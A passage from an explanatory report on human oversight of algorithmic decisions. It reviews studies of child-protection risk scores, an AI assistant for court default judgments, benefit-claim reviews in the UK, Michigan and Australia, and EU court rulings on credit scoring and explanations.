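The teams paid attention to very high and very low scores and ignored the middle. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number for me". The screen also showed how likely the agency was to remove a child with each score, which was under 5 percent for scores below 9 and 35 percent for a score of 20. Both a 12 and a 20 therefore meant well below an even chance of removal. But the teams discussed only the score from 1 to 20, and none of them used the percentages to decide what level of risk should lead to an investigation.

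Nobody questioned the score when it matched the team's view, but when it did not, the team usually looked for reasons why the tool was wrong. Only two decisions changed, after scores of 16 and 20, and both times the team moved towards taking action. Some objections were sound, such as that the tool could not take account of a fresh injury described in the new report. Others were based on a misunderstanding, as staff expected the score to reflect parents' criminal records, which the tool did not use.

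This is not clearly algorithm aversion, since Eiermann and colleagues found no resistance to the tool in principle and the staff were not reacting to a record of mistakes. The order of events may explain more, because a team that has already agreed on a decision must reopen it to use the score. Accepting every score that confirms a decision is also risky. If misleading old records shaped both the decision and the score, the match makes the team more confident without adding evidence. The transcripts do not cover what later happened to the children, so they cannot show whether the teams were right to keep to their decisions.

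Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, did follow the children in another Colorado county, by linking them to hospital records from across the state. Their experiment covered 4,681 children in 2,832 reports between November 2020 and March 2022. For about half of the families, chosen at random, the teams could look up the score during their discussion, and they did so in at least 73 percent of cases.

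Hospital admissions for injuries were 21 percent lower among children whose teams had access to the score. If the tool made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 7 times in 100. An index combining six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about 5 times in 100. The researchers had specified the six kinds of visit before the trial, but not how they would combine them. All six were less common among children whose teams had the score, though none of the differences passed the usual 5 percent test by itself. The trial is therefore encouraging but not conclusive.

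The teams achieved this without following the score. They investigated about the same share of children at every score with or without the tool, so measuring how often their decisions agreed with the score would not have revealed the tool's influence.

Yet the teams seem to have chosen better with the score. Investigators found an injury in about 11 percent of the children they visited when the team had the score, compared with 6 percent when it did not. Later harm was also somewhat lower with the score among children the teams decided not to investigate. The teams' notes mentioned siblings and custody slightly more often, and used more words about timing, such as "prior" and "new". Grimon and Mills think the score summarised a long family history, so the teams could pay more attention to what had changed. They can't rule out that any reminder to consider the history would have had the same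 effect.

They also estimated what would have happened if the agency had simply investigated the 30 percent of children with the highest scores. Even on assumptions that favoured the algorithm, the teams with the tool did at least as well, although the difference could be due to chance.

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors received a score along with the usual case records. Foster placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the rest. Later reports of maltreatment fell, so shifting decisions towards the score appears to have helped.

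*Routinized Deference* (2025), a working paper based on national data from 2010 to 2023, found that after agencies adopted such tools, they carried out no more investigations than before, and a substantially smaller share confirmed maltreatment. The paper argues that staff under time pressure default to the tool's recommendation. That would explain the fall, but agency-level data cannot show why individual caseworkers decided as they did.

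### Checking a recommendation against the file

A statement about a document gives reviewers something specific to verify, which a risk score does not. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tested such statements on debt cases from the Superior Court of Los Angeles. A default judgment is a ruling for the creditor because the debtor never responded. Court staff still have to check more than a dozen legal requirements in about four minutes per case.

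People can approve cases too readily even when no computer recommends it. In a random sample of 92 requests reviewed without a computer's help, the court had rejected none on the grounds the researchers examined, although the researchers found six with defects serious enough for rejection.

In the experiment, 66 law students reviewed 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. One group worked alone, and the other used an assistant based on a language model. The assistant indicated whether each of seven requirements was met, gave a short explanation and cited the relevant quotation or table in the case file. A student could check the date of the last payment, for example, by reading the quoted sentence and opening the page it came from.

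Students with the assistant were 5.3 points more accurate on the average requirement and took 25.9 percent less time. They gained most when they had to find a single fact in a long file. Errors about the balance owed fell by 62 percent.

Students who used the assistant also caught most of its mistakes. On six of the seven requirements they were more accurate than the assistant alone, though by small margins that could be due to chance. They still showed some automation bias, accepting a few wrong recommendations in cases that unaided students had judged correctly, but the correct recommendations they adopted more than made up for these errors.

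The citations probably contributed, but the experiment did not measure how much, because no group used the assistant without them. Worledge and colleagues point to earlier research in which explanations of a model's reasoning made people accept more wrong answers, while explanations that helped them verify an answer reduced the problem. Court staff with four minutes per case might open fewer of the cited pages than the students did. Citations also help reviewers catch a wrong claim about a document more than they help them notice a document the assistant overlooked.

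### Why the results differ

The studies differ most clearly in what the reviewers had to set against the output.

| Study | What reviewers had that the system lacked | How they could check the output |
|---|---|---|
| Gosciak and colleagues | Their own knowledge of the rules | They could not look anything up |
| Lee and colleagues | Recommendation letters and the university's priorities | Read the application |
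| Eiermann and colleagues; Grimon and Mills | The new report about the child | Look up the family's records |
| Worledge and colleagues | No extra documents | Open the cited passage |

Reviewers have good reason to depart from a system when they have information it did not use. The child protection teams had the new report, which the tool did not use, and could reasonably decide against a high score. The loan specialists who tested different displays of a credit score had no such extra information, and they were less accurate when they departed from the model. Grimon and Mills suggest that deliberately leaving some information out of a tool may even help, so that staff know what they can contribute.

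A technical fault caused a screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to display wrong scores for some families, and nobody noticed for some time. According to research by De-Arteaga and co-authors that Lee and colleagues summarise, hotline staff handling these real cases were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. They had other information about the family, which apparently led them away from the wrong scores.

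Expertise helps less reliably. Cheng's *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* reports that less experienced child abuse hotline workers made decisions closer to the algorithm's scores than senior workers who had done the job before the tool was introduced. The newer staff may have been deferring to the tool, or they may rely more on the recorded history from which it computes the score, and so would agree with it anyway. Among the food assistance caseworkers, years of experience were only weakly related to accuracy. Wrong suggestions reduced their accuracy most on questions that most of their colleagues could answer alone, so knowing the subject did not protect them either.

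More time plausibly helps reviewers, but this is poorly tested. The caseworkers spent a median of 37 seconds on each question, while the teams in Douglas County discussed each report for 12 minutes on average. In Grimon and Mills's trial, the benefits came almost entirely from complex cases, including those that teams discussed for at least 15 minutes. But none of these experiments varied the time reviewers were given, so the effect of time can't be separated from the difficulty of the case.

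The consequences of disagreeing with a system also influence reviewers. In Allegheny County, a supervisor who decides not to investigate a family with a score of 18 or more has to go through an override process, while following the score requires no such step. *Why Do I Care What's Similar?* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) describes this process and reports that the hotline workers and supervisors studied felt pressure from the organisation over how much to rely on the tool. Even in Douglas County, where the score was not binding, one team worried that a supervisor might reverse its decision because of the score.

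Letting reviewers override a recommendation does not guarantee fairer decisions. Lee and colleagues cite a study of bail in Kentucky, where judges could override a recommendation based on a risk score. They did so to impose harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. In Allegheny County, by contrast, the algorithm alone would have produced a 20 percent gap between the rates at which Black and white children were investigated, and staff discretion narrowed it to 9 percent. Rittenhouse found that introducing the same tool also reduced racial disparities compared with earlier decisions. Both findings can hold because staff using the tool can produce smaller disparities than either staff or the tool alone.

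A supervisor in Allegheny County may notice good evidence against a high score and still order the investigation, because overriding the score means more work and personal blame if the child comes to harm. In the records, this looks like automation bias. Training the supervisor to spot the tool's errors would not help, because the supervisor already spotted this one. The county would have to change what it asks of people who disagree with the score.

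## Choosing which cases people review, and making the review count

Allegheny County's hotline staff consider every report. Most lenders and benefit agencies receive too many applications to do the same, so a system decides most of them and staff review a selection. Reviewers can correct mistakes only in the cases they receive, and only if they are right about those cases more often than the system is.

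### Abstention and learning to defer

The simplest way to select cases for review is by the system's uncertainty. Under abstention, the system withholds its recommendation when its uncertainty exceeds a set limit, and a person decides without it. Sargeant and colleagues compare this with what they call selective friction, in which the reviewer sees every prediction and a yellow flag marks the uncertain ones. Abstention prevents automation bias in the uncertain cases, but it also removes information that might have helped. It makes sense only if people decide those cases better without the prediction, and Sargeant and colleagues argue that they often don't.

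The measure of uncertainty used to select cases for review has to suit the decision. Entropy, which Sargeant and colleagues use, is highest for a prediction of 50 percent. But if a bank requires a 90 percent chance of repayment, an applicant with a 50 percent chance is a clear refusal. If the bank gains 600 euros from a good loan and loses 5,400 from a default, approving that applicant would lose it 2,400 euros on average. Approving an applicant at 89 percent would lose it only 60 euros on average, so slightly favorable new information could justify approval. A bank that selected cases by entropy would send its loan officers many clear refusals and leave out the close calls.

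Learning to defer also takes the reviewer's ability into account. The developers train the system on past cases for which they know both the right answer and what reviewers decided, and it learns to pass on the cases where a person is more likely to be right. Suppose the system errs with probability *m* in a certain kind of case and the reviewer with probability *h*, an error costs *c*, and a review costs *r*. Passing the case on is worthwhile if

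(*m* − *h*) × *c* > *r*.

If the system errs in 40 percent of such cases, the reviewer errs in 30 percent, and an error costs 600 euros, a review saves 60 euros on average. The review is worth paying for if it costs less than that. If the system and the reviewer are both guessing, the case should stay with the system unless someone can obtain new information.

But few organisations know *h*. They have records of how reviewers decided the cases they received, but those cases are rarely typical, and *h* changes when experienced staff leave.

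### Ten thousand applications

Suppose an agency receives 10,000 applications. The system makes the wrong decision on 40 percent of the 1,000 nearest the threshold and 5 percent of the rest. The agency sends those 1,000 to reviewers, whose decisions replace the system's.

| | Applications | Errors by the system alone | Errors if reviewers are wrong in 30% | Errors if reviewers are wrong in 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
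| Nearest the threshold | 1,000 | 400 | 300 | 450 |
| All others | 9,000 | 450 | 450 | 450 |
| Total | 10,000 | 850 | 750 | 900 |

The better reviewers remove 100 errors, and the weaker ones add 50. The two arrangements look the same from the outside because a person has examined every difficult case in both.

The agency can test whether its reviewers reduce errors or add to them. It can let the system's answer stand in a random sample of the difficult cases, send the rest to reviewers, and have experts establish the right answer for both groups. It needs about 350 cases in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 40 to 30 percent, and about 1,500 in each to detect a rise from 40 to 45 percent. If it doesn't want to leave real applicants with the system's answer, it can run the same test on old cases.

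Even perfect reviewers would leave 450 errors, all in files nobody opened. The easy cases contain more errors than the hard ones because there are nine times as many easy cases. Moving the limit to give reviewers another 1,000 files would not help much, because if reviewers are wrong more than 5 percent of the time, a typical batch would end up with more errors than it started with.

A random audit of the unopened files is a better use of some of that time. If the agency checks 300 of the 9,000 and finds 15 wrong, it can estimate that about 2.5 to 7.5 percent of them are wrong, or 225 to 675 files. If it checks 1,000 and finds 50 wrong, the range narrows to roughly 330 to 570. The audit corrects only a few errors, but it mainly helps the agency learn how many there are and what they have in common. For instance, most may come from one office where staff enter weekly wages as monthly ones.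 The agency can then correct that mistake throughout the 9,000 files.

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs such audits every year. According to DWP's *Background information and methodology note*, specially trained staff who were independent of the original decision recently checked 3,998 randomly selected claims for Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. The sample covered only 0.07 percent of claimants. If a quarter of the claims in a simple random sample of that size are wrong, the estimated error rate is accurate to within about 1.3 percentage points. The audits also produce the official estimate of overpayments, which was 8.5 percent of Universal Credit spending in 2025-26, down from 9.7 percent a year earlier, according to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026).

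An audit of payments misses people the agency refused, so the agency also needs to audit a sample of refusals. The error rate among refusals may be much higher than among payments. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) cites an error rate of 44 percent for denials of food assistance in the United States, although the official measure also counts procedural faults such as an unclear notice.

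### Simulated reviews of food assistance

Agencies can select cases for review by risk, specific discrepancies in the file, or both. Chohlas-Wood simulated all three approaches for SNAP, where a state must soon share the cost of benefits if its payment error rate reaches 6 percent. In the 2024 data, 26 states and the District of Columbia started at or above that level.

In the first strategy, a statistical model ranks cases by their risk of error. Reviewers start with the riskiest and check the same parts of each file, such as earnings and rent. Each part takes 10 minutes, and the reviewer has an even chance of correcting any error in it. In the second, a language model flags specific mismatches, and a reviewer spends 5 minutes on each flag. The third combines the two: reviewers check all the flags, starting with the riskiest cases, and then search the cases without flags.

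Risk scores alone brought the error rate below 6 percent in 25 of the 27 jurisdictions, compared with 19 for flags alone and 26 for the combination. Where both risk scores alone and the combination succeeded, risk scores alone typically cost about seven times as much as the combination. The states differed widely. In California, flags brought the error rate below 6 percent with about a tenth of the staff time that risk scores needed. In Massachusetts, flags alone could not bring the rate below 6 percent because too many errors left no trace in the documents.

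These results rely on assumed accuracy rates, and no language model read a case file to produce them. Chohlas-Wood assumed that 80 percent of flags point to a real error, that the model flags 80 percent of the errors it could detect, and that reviewers correct 80 percent of the real errors they check. These assumptions and the 5-minute check largely determine the cost. If 64 percent of flags lead to a correction (0.8 × 0.8), each correction takes about 8 minutes (5 / 0.64). If only 17 percent of flags were right, as in the earlier fraud check, each correction would take about 37 minutes.

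Chohlas-Wood tested detection and correction rates of 60 and 100 percent, and the combination remained cheaper in most places. He did not vary the precision of the flags on its own, but another of his tests gives a hint of the effect. When each flag took 10 minutes to check instead of 5, risk scores alone still cost 4.2 times as much as the combination. Halving the precision to 40 percent would add about the same amount of work, because it would double the number of flags for the same number of real errors. Unlike longer checks, it could also cause reviewers to miss real mistakes, because in the combined strategy they never search a flagged case for other errors, even if the flag is false.

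The combination's advantage also shrinks if reviewers are better at ordinary searches than assumed. When they correct 80 percent of errors instead of half, using risk scores alone costs 2.8 times as much as the combination.

The simulation counts staff time and payment errors. It doesn't measure how long households wait, how many extra documents they must find or how many households the agency wrongly refuses. A false flag takes up 5 minutes of staff time in the simulation, but it could leave a family without food money for a week. A state should therefore start with a pilot that measures the precision of the flags and the delay, since the simulation can't provide either figure.

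### Universal Credit and the 21 percent

The UK already reviews benefit claims on a large scale. DWP started its Targeted Case Reviews in 2022 with seven staff, and by March 2025 about 6,000 people worked on them. An agent first looks through the claim. If the review goes ahead, the claimant has two weeks to send evidence, usually online, and then answers questions by telephone. DWP may suspend the payments of people who miss the deadline.

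Until recently, DWP selected these cases by simple rules or at random. In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reported that DWP was testing a machine learning model to select them. DWP says that its staff will always make the decisions and that some of the criteria must stay confidential. A month earlier, it had told an MP that it does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", according to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). That statement can be consistent with the test, because the model only proposes claims for review, and an agent who then suspects fraud makes the referral.

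DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025) counts 243,600 incorrect claims in 1,149,940 reviews up to March 2025. Critics of the trial point out that only 21 percent of reviews find a payment error, a matching figure from the Administrative Fairness Lab at York Law School. These reviews took place before the trial, so the figure does not measure the new model's precision. It also includes claimants whom DWP was underpaying, and some cases that DWP had picked at random to look for new kinds of error.

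The share of targeted reviews that find an error has fallen as the programme has grown, from 32 percent in the first year to 24 and then 20. DWP's annual random audit for 2024-25 found errors in 24 percent of claims, so the targeted reviews found errors less often than random selection did. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports DWP's view that the two rates are hard to compare, because the audit counts any error of 10p or more while the reviews look for larger sums. That is a fair point, and DWP could resolve it by comparing the targeted reviews with the reviews it already does of randomly picked cases. The same agents check both in the same way, so the error rate in the random cases is the right benchmark for the rules and for the new model.

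Reviews with a low hit rate can still be good value for the government. These cost about £358 million over three years, or £311 each. DWP estimates that they saved £1,168 million, or about £1,016 each, although much of this is a forecast of overpayments that would otherwise have continued. The estimate leaves out the burden on claimants. About 906,000 reviews found nothing wrong, and many of those claimants had to gather documents and worried about their payments. *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026) presents the first empirical study of the reviews, based on interviews with 22 claimants. So few interviews can't show how common a problem is, but they can reveal problems that DWP's figures don't include.

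DWP has more experience with another model, which has checked requests for advances since 2022. An advance is money that a new claimant can receive before the first regular payment. The model scores each request for the risk of fraud, and DWP pauses the high-risk ones until a caseworker has looked at them. The caseworkers also receive randomly chosen requests, and they do not see the scores or know which requests the model selected.

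This is a good design because the caseworker's decision is also used to judge whether the model was right. If caseworkers knew that the model had flagged a request, they might look harder for fraud and find more of it, and the model would seem more accurate than it is. Under these conditions, DWP found the model about three times as effective at identifying risk as random selection. But the savings were small. In a December 2025 letter, DWP told MPs that caseworkers had rejected about 7,000 flagged requests in three years, which saved less than £5 million. In 2024-25 alone, DWP paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion, according to the fairness assessment in its *Universal Credit Advances Model*.

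### Who has to wait

Review takes time, and some groups may wait more often than others. Sargeant and colleagues argue that a lender that sends uncertain cases to its staff will do so most often for applicants with little recorded history. Of two people equally likely to repay, one could then get an answer at once while the other waits for a loan officer.

Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 applicants have thin files. The system sends 28 percent of them to review and 8 percent of the other 9,000, which makes 1,000 reviews. If a review takes ten days and everyone else gets an answer on the same day, applicants with thin files wait 2.8 days on average and the others wait 0.8.

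Whether that is unfair depends partly on how good the reviewers are. If they reduce the error rate in these cases from 40 to 30 percent, they prevent 28 errors per 1,000 applicants with thin files and 8 per 1,000 among the others, so the people who wait longest also benefit most. If the reviewers are wrong 45 percent of the time, the same people get the longest delays and the most additional errors. Abolishing the review would remove the delay, but the system would still be wrong in 40 percent of these cases.

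These numbers are invented, and Sargeant and colleagues also reason from a hypothetical credit model without measuring delays. The nearest real measurement comes from the advances model, which selects cases by fraud risk, not uncertainty. The National Audit Office reports a median delay of one day, the same as for DWP's other fraud checks. That is reassuring about the typical case, but the median does not show how long the slowest cases took, which matters because people ask for an advance when they need money quickly.

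The model selected claimants aged 45 and over, and those who were not UK nationals, more often than the fraud found among them justified. Age was the only one of the nine characteristics protected by equality law that DWP could test, because too few claimants had answered its optional questions about the others. The Administrative Fairness Lab says that earlier DWP tools also flagged disabled people disproportionately. The published assessment doesn't show whether this model does the same.

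An organisation that sends uncertain cases to human review should record, for each group, how many people have their cases reviewed, how long they wait and how often the review improves the result. It can shorten the wait by asking for any missing document when the person applies. An agency can also keep paying an existing claimant while it checks the claim, as HMRC now does for the first month.

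### Michigan and Robodebt

In Michigan, computers and staff both made fraud findings in the same benefit programme. From October 2013, the state's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to look for discrepancies between records. MiDAS could send a claimant a questionnaire, issue a fraud finding and impose a penalty without a staff member seeing the case. Magesh and colleagues mention more than 20,000 false accusations and fines of up to $100,000. The state later reviewed its fraud findings up to August 2015 and reported the following error rates.

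| How the agency reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some staff involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

These figures imply about 44,000 wrong findings. The total of 20,000 comes from an earlier stage of the review, which covered 22,427 automated cases and found 93 percent of them wrong.

Even when a person had taken part, the agency wrongly accused more than four people in ten, so staff involvement did not make the findings reliable. It is less certain that staff halved the error rate, as the table seems to show, because the agency did not assign cases to them at random. They may have received the cases with stronger evidence, where the findings would have been right more often anyway. "Some involvement" could also mean either that a member of staff interviewed the claimant or that they only approved a letter.

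Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, went wrong at an earlier step, when it estimated people's income. The government compared the income that benefit recipients had reported every two weeks with their annual income from the tax office. If the two did not match and the person did not explain why, the government spread the annual figure evenly over the year.

Suppose someone received benefits for 26 weeks without earning anything, then found a job that paid 2,000 Australian dollars a fortnight for the rest of the year. Their annual income of 26,000 dollars averages 1,000 a fortnight, although they never earned that amount in any fortnight. Using the average would make it look as if they had concealed 1,000 dollars in every fortnight on benefits, even though they had correctly reported earning nothing.

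The government treated the resulting estimate as a debt unless the person disproved it, often with payslips from years earlier. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least 1.73 billion dollars from about 433,000 people and had recovered about 751 million from 381,000 of them. A Royal Commission, a formal public inquiry, condemned the scheme in 2023.

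A discrepancy between annual and fortnightly income can be a good reason to review a case. A caseworker could have asked the employer for the payment dates and often settled the question in minutes. Robodebt left that work to the claimant and treated a failure to reply as confirmation. Adding a confidence figure would not have fixed the problem, because the government had no evidence of income in the fortnights in question.

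### What a reviewer needs

The time a review takes varies widely. DWP's agents completed an average of 1.07 targeted reviews per working day in 2024-25, while Chohlas-Wood's hypothetical reviewers needed 5 minutes per flag. Reviewing the 1,000 difficult applications would take about 935 working days at DWP's pace and 83 hours at 5 minutes each. Five minutes may be enough when a pay stub contradicts one typed figure, but the case of a self-employed couple with undeclared savings may take a full day. None of the experiments on loan officers and caseworkers varied the time available, so an organisation has to find the right amount by testing its own cases.

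**Evidence.** The reviewer should have information that the system did not use, or at least the documents it took its facts from. Law students who could open the cited page of a court file caught most of an assistant's mistakes. DWP staff often have less to check against. The National Audit Office found that DWP's computer systems are not fully connected, so staff cannot see everything the department already knows about a claimant. They may ask for a document that a colleague received last month, or miss an error that another screen would show.

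Someone who finds a mistake must be able to change the result. DWP uses about 2,600 agents from an outside company for its reviews, and they must pass any case that needs a decision to DWP's own staff. This keeps public decisions with public officials, but the official who decides may not have spoken to the claimant, so they need the agent's full notes and the freedom to reopen the case. In Allegheny County, departing from a high score requires more paperwork than following it. To avoid discouraging overrides, an organisation could ask for the same short explanation in both cases.

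Reviewers can record their own judgement before seeing the system's score, so that they cannot simply adopt its view and the organisation can later compare the two. The evidence on whether this improves decisions is mixed. Recording a view first probably kept child protection teams in Douglas County from deferring to their tool, but it may also have stopped them from learning from it. A bank could ask its officers to record a provisional view and then, only if the system disagrees, to name the fact that explains the difference. DWP's method of hiding the score altogether suits cases where the caseworker can establish the truth without it.

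**Recorded reasons.** The override rate alone doesn't show whether reviewers improve decisions. Suppose the system gets 400 of 1,000 difficult cases wrong and reviewers change 300 of its decisions. If 200 of the changes are right and 100 wrong, 300 errors remain. If 125 are right and 175 wrong, the total rises to 450. These are the good and bad reviewers from the table above, and both override 30 percent of decisions. The record should therefore contain the system's output, the reviewer's first and final decisions, the evidence that changed their mind and, later, the outcome. Reasons should be specific enough to check, such as "new job contract received" rather than "seemed reliable". There is little direct evidence that writing down reasons improves decisions, but without them nobody can tell which kinds of override to encourage.

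**Feedback on outcomes.** Reviewers can't correct their habits if they never learn how their cases ended. A lender can give only partial feedback because it sees repayment only on the loans it makes. If an officer overrides an approval, the bank never learns whether the customer would have repaid. Its records therefore show every failed loan that a generous officer approved, but not the good customers that a cautious officer turned away. A benefit agency can give fairer feedback by having experts re-examine a random sample of each reviewer's decisions. Feedback can also improve the whole process. DWP found in its reviews that many claimants fail to report changes in their circumstances, so it is introducing regular requests to confirm the details of a claim. It expects this to save around £1 billion over five years.

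Staff satisfaction is a poor substitute for measuring outcomes. Magesh and colleagues worked with Colorado's labour department on an assistant that suggests questions for unemployment claimants and their former employers. In a randomised trial using real past cases, staff rated the assistant highly and did substantially better with it than the historical record. But colleagues who worked without it did equally well and took no longer. If the department had compared the assistant only with past performance, it would have credited the assistant with an improvement it did not cause. The assistant may have made staff more consistent with each other, which is a separate benefit.

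A named person should be accountable for the system and have the power to change the threshold, pay for the audits and switch the system off. DWP's public record for its advances model names the responsible team and has a field for a senior responsible owner. Naming an owner is useful only if the organisation also attributes its errors correctly, and auditors and DWP have disagreed for years about how to do that. When a claimant fails to declare income from another benefit, DWP may record the overpayment as the claimant's error, even if DWP pays that other benefit itself. The National Audit Office considers such cases official errors. DWP estimates that it overpaid £62 million in 2025-26 because it had not taken income from other benefits into account. If DWP attributes these errors to claimants, its managers have less reason to connect their own databases.

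### Does human oversight only move the blame?

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, criticized the whole idea of human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He studied 41 policies that require or encourage it and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. In his view, the policies make things worse by giving agencies an excuse to use faulty systems, since a person is supposed to catch the errors, and by shifting responsibility from the managers who chose the system to the staff who work with it.

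Much of what happened in the UK and Michigan supports him. HMRC stressed that its staff had made each decision to stop child benefit, but most of the families who lost it were entitled to it, and the temporary staff had to decide without the payroll check. Caseworkers in that position can be blamed for errors they have no realistic chance of preventing.

Oversight seems to have worked for the child protection teams in the Colorado hospital-records trial and for the law students with the court assistant. In both cases, the reviewers had additional information or a quick way to check the output. These results justify review by people who have this kind of support, but not the kind of review that Green criticises.

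A second reply is that removing people does not remove the errors, as Michigan's automated findings show. Rather than full automation, Green proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and produce evidence that their form of oversight works before they rely on it. The public should then be able to examine that justification.

This demand is reasonable, and the example of 10,000 applications shows what it would involve. The agency would have to measure how often its reviewers are wrong about the difficult cases, compare that with the error rate of the system alone, and audit the files that nobody opens. If reviewers are wrong 45 percent of the time, the agency cannot cite them as a safeguard. It has to give them better evidence or more time, and it should not refuse anyone or stop a payment based on their review until a new test shows an improvement.

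## What the law requires of reviewers and owes to applicants

Few laws require a lender or agency to prove that its reviewers improve decisions. Most deal with whether a person took part in the decision at all, and what the applicant can find out and do afterwards. The European Union has gone furthest, mainly through two court rulings on credit scores.

### When a score is already a decision

Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, people have the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. A company may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if an EU or national law allows it and protects the person's interests. If the company relies on a contract or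 consent, the person can still give their view, contest the decision, and demand that someone at the company look at the case.

The word "solely" seems to let lenders avoid the rule by having an employee confirm each refusal. The Court of Justice of the EU rejected one version of this workaround in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA. A woman, called OQ in the judgment, was refused a loan after SCHUFA passed on negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA what information it held, it told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it took no decisions, because its customers decided whom to lend to.

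The court disagreed, holding that calculating a probability that someone will repay is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the result. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the credit bureau would not have to explain anything to applicants, and the bank usually could not explain the score because it does not know how the bureau calculated it.

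A loan officer's signature on the refusal therefore does not exempt the score from Article 22. But the court did not say how to measure a bank's reliance on a score, because the question it received already assumed strong reliance. Frequent agreement between officers' decisions and the scores would not prove strong reliance, since officers may have found in the file the same unpaid bills that lowered the score. A bank that denies relying strongly on the score would need records of cases in which its officers departed from it, with their reasons.

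The ruling is also less clear about a bank that calculates its own scores. Such a bank has the information an applicant needs, so the gap that worried the court is smaller. Whether the decision is "solely" automated then depends on whether the officer plays a real enough part in it. The court's concern about evasion suggests that an officer's signature alone would not be enough, but the court did not have to decide that.

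Once a score counts as a decision, it is unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies. If a national law authorises it, that law must require the company to use "appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures", keep the risk of errors low, correct inaccurate data and prevent discrimination. This is the closest the ruling comes to requiring calibration, though the court set no test and no permitted error. If applicants whom a bureau rates 80 percent likely to repay do so only 60 percent of the time, the bureau would find it hard to call its procedure appropriate, at least if lenders base their thresholds on the percentages.

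### What an explanation has to contain

The second case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month, after the credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet had scored her automatically. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet gave her information that suggested her credit standing was very good, although she had evidently failed the assessment used for the contract. A court appointed an expert to determine what the company had to disclose to her. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. So that she could check this information, the expert also wanted a list of scores that the company had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

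The Court of Justice of the EU ruled in February 2025 that she had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how. Neither a formula nor a description of every step in the calculation is enough, because most people could not follow either one. The company must give an explanation even if its system is complex. It also had to explain why the favourable result it had reported to her differed from the one behind the refusal.

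Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. Under the ruling, a company that objects must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. The Court of Justice of the EU held that EU law does not allow a blanket rule like Austria's, which generally denied people access where a trade secret was at stake. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an explanation could be suitable if it shows how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

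### If your debts had been lower

Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation. Take a bank that requires a 90 percent chance of repayment and an applicant whose chance is 80 percent. In a logistic model, 80 percent corresponds to a sum of 1.39 and 90 percent to a sum of 2.20, so the applicant is 0.81 short. If every 100 euros of monthly debt payments lowers the sum by 0.30, the bank can work out the missing amount:

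0.81 / 0.30 × 100 = 270 euros.

The bank can tell the applicant, "We would have approved the loan if your monthly debt payments had been 270 euros lower." The applicant needs no mathematics to understand this. Someone who has already paid off a car loan would also see that the bank used old data.

There are usually many such explanations for one refusal. If each year as a customer adds 0.10 to the sum, the bank could just as truthfully say that it would have approved someone who had been a customer for eight years longer, which doesn't help a person who needs the money now. It could also combine changes, such as 100 euros less debt and five more years as a customer. The court did not say which explanation a company has to choose, so a bank could technically comply with the ruling by giving one that the applicant can neither act on nor dispute.

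A credit bureau knows the score but not always the lender's threshold. SCHUFA's published points show that someone who has just settled a payment disruption scores 164 points less for that criterion than someone who never had one, but they don't show whether another 164 points would have been enough for a particular bank. The bureau and the bank have to combine their information to explain the refusal as well as the score.

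A counterfactual describes a change that would alter the model's decision. A borrower who moves a debt to a spouse's name may pass the threshold without becoming any more likely to repay. Another equally accurate model might have required a different change. The bank should therefore not present the 270 euros as a guarantee of approval, especially if it expects to retrain the model before the applicant comes back.

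### Can an applicant demand the confidence level?

Neither ruling mentions a right to a confidence level, and the answer depends on what the figure is.

An applicant can probably get her own predicted probability. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the court treated a credit profile as personal data even though the company had generated it, so the customer could ask for the profile. The same reasoning should cover a stored statement that an applicant has an 80 percent chance of repaying. This right matters less in practice if the bureau stores only a score in points, not a probability.

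Applicants would find it harder to claim a range around that figure. The beekeeper with ten comparable borrowers and the applicant with 4,000 would both learn that they had an 80 percent chance of repaying, and both could receive the same explanation about 270 euros of debt. Neither would learn how little the bank knew about the beekeeper. If the bank had used the width of the range to decide who went to a loan officer, the range would be part of the procedure "actually applied", and there would be a good argument for disclosing it. If nobody had calculated a range, an applicant probably could not make the bank produce one.

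Applicants have an even weaker claim to test results, because a model's calibration error or a flag's precision describes thousands of cases, not one person's data. An applicant could argue that these figures are relevant to the procedure, since the court used broad language, but the court also wanted explanations to be short. Applicants have a stronger claim to know which group the bank compared them with. The SCHUFA judgment describes scoring as placing a person in a group of people with comparable characteristics, and someone placed in the wrong group has reason to contest the score.

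Both cases concern what applicants may know, and neither helps a loan officer who wants to see how well the system is calibrated.

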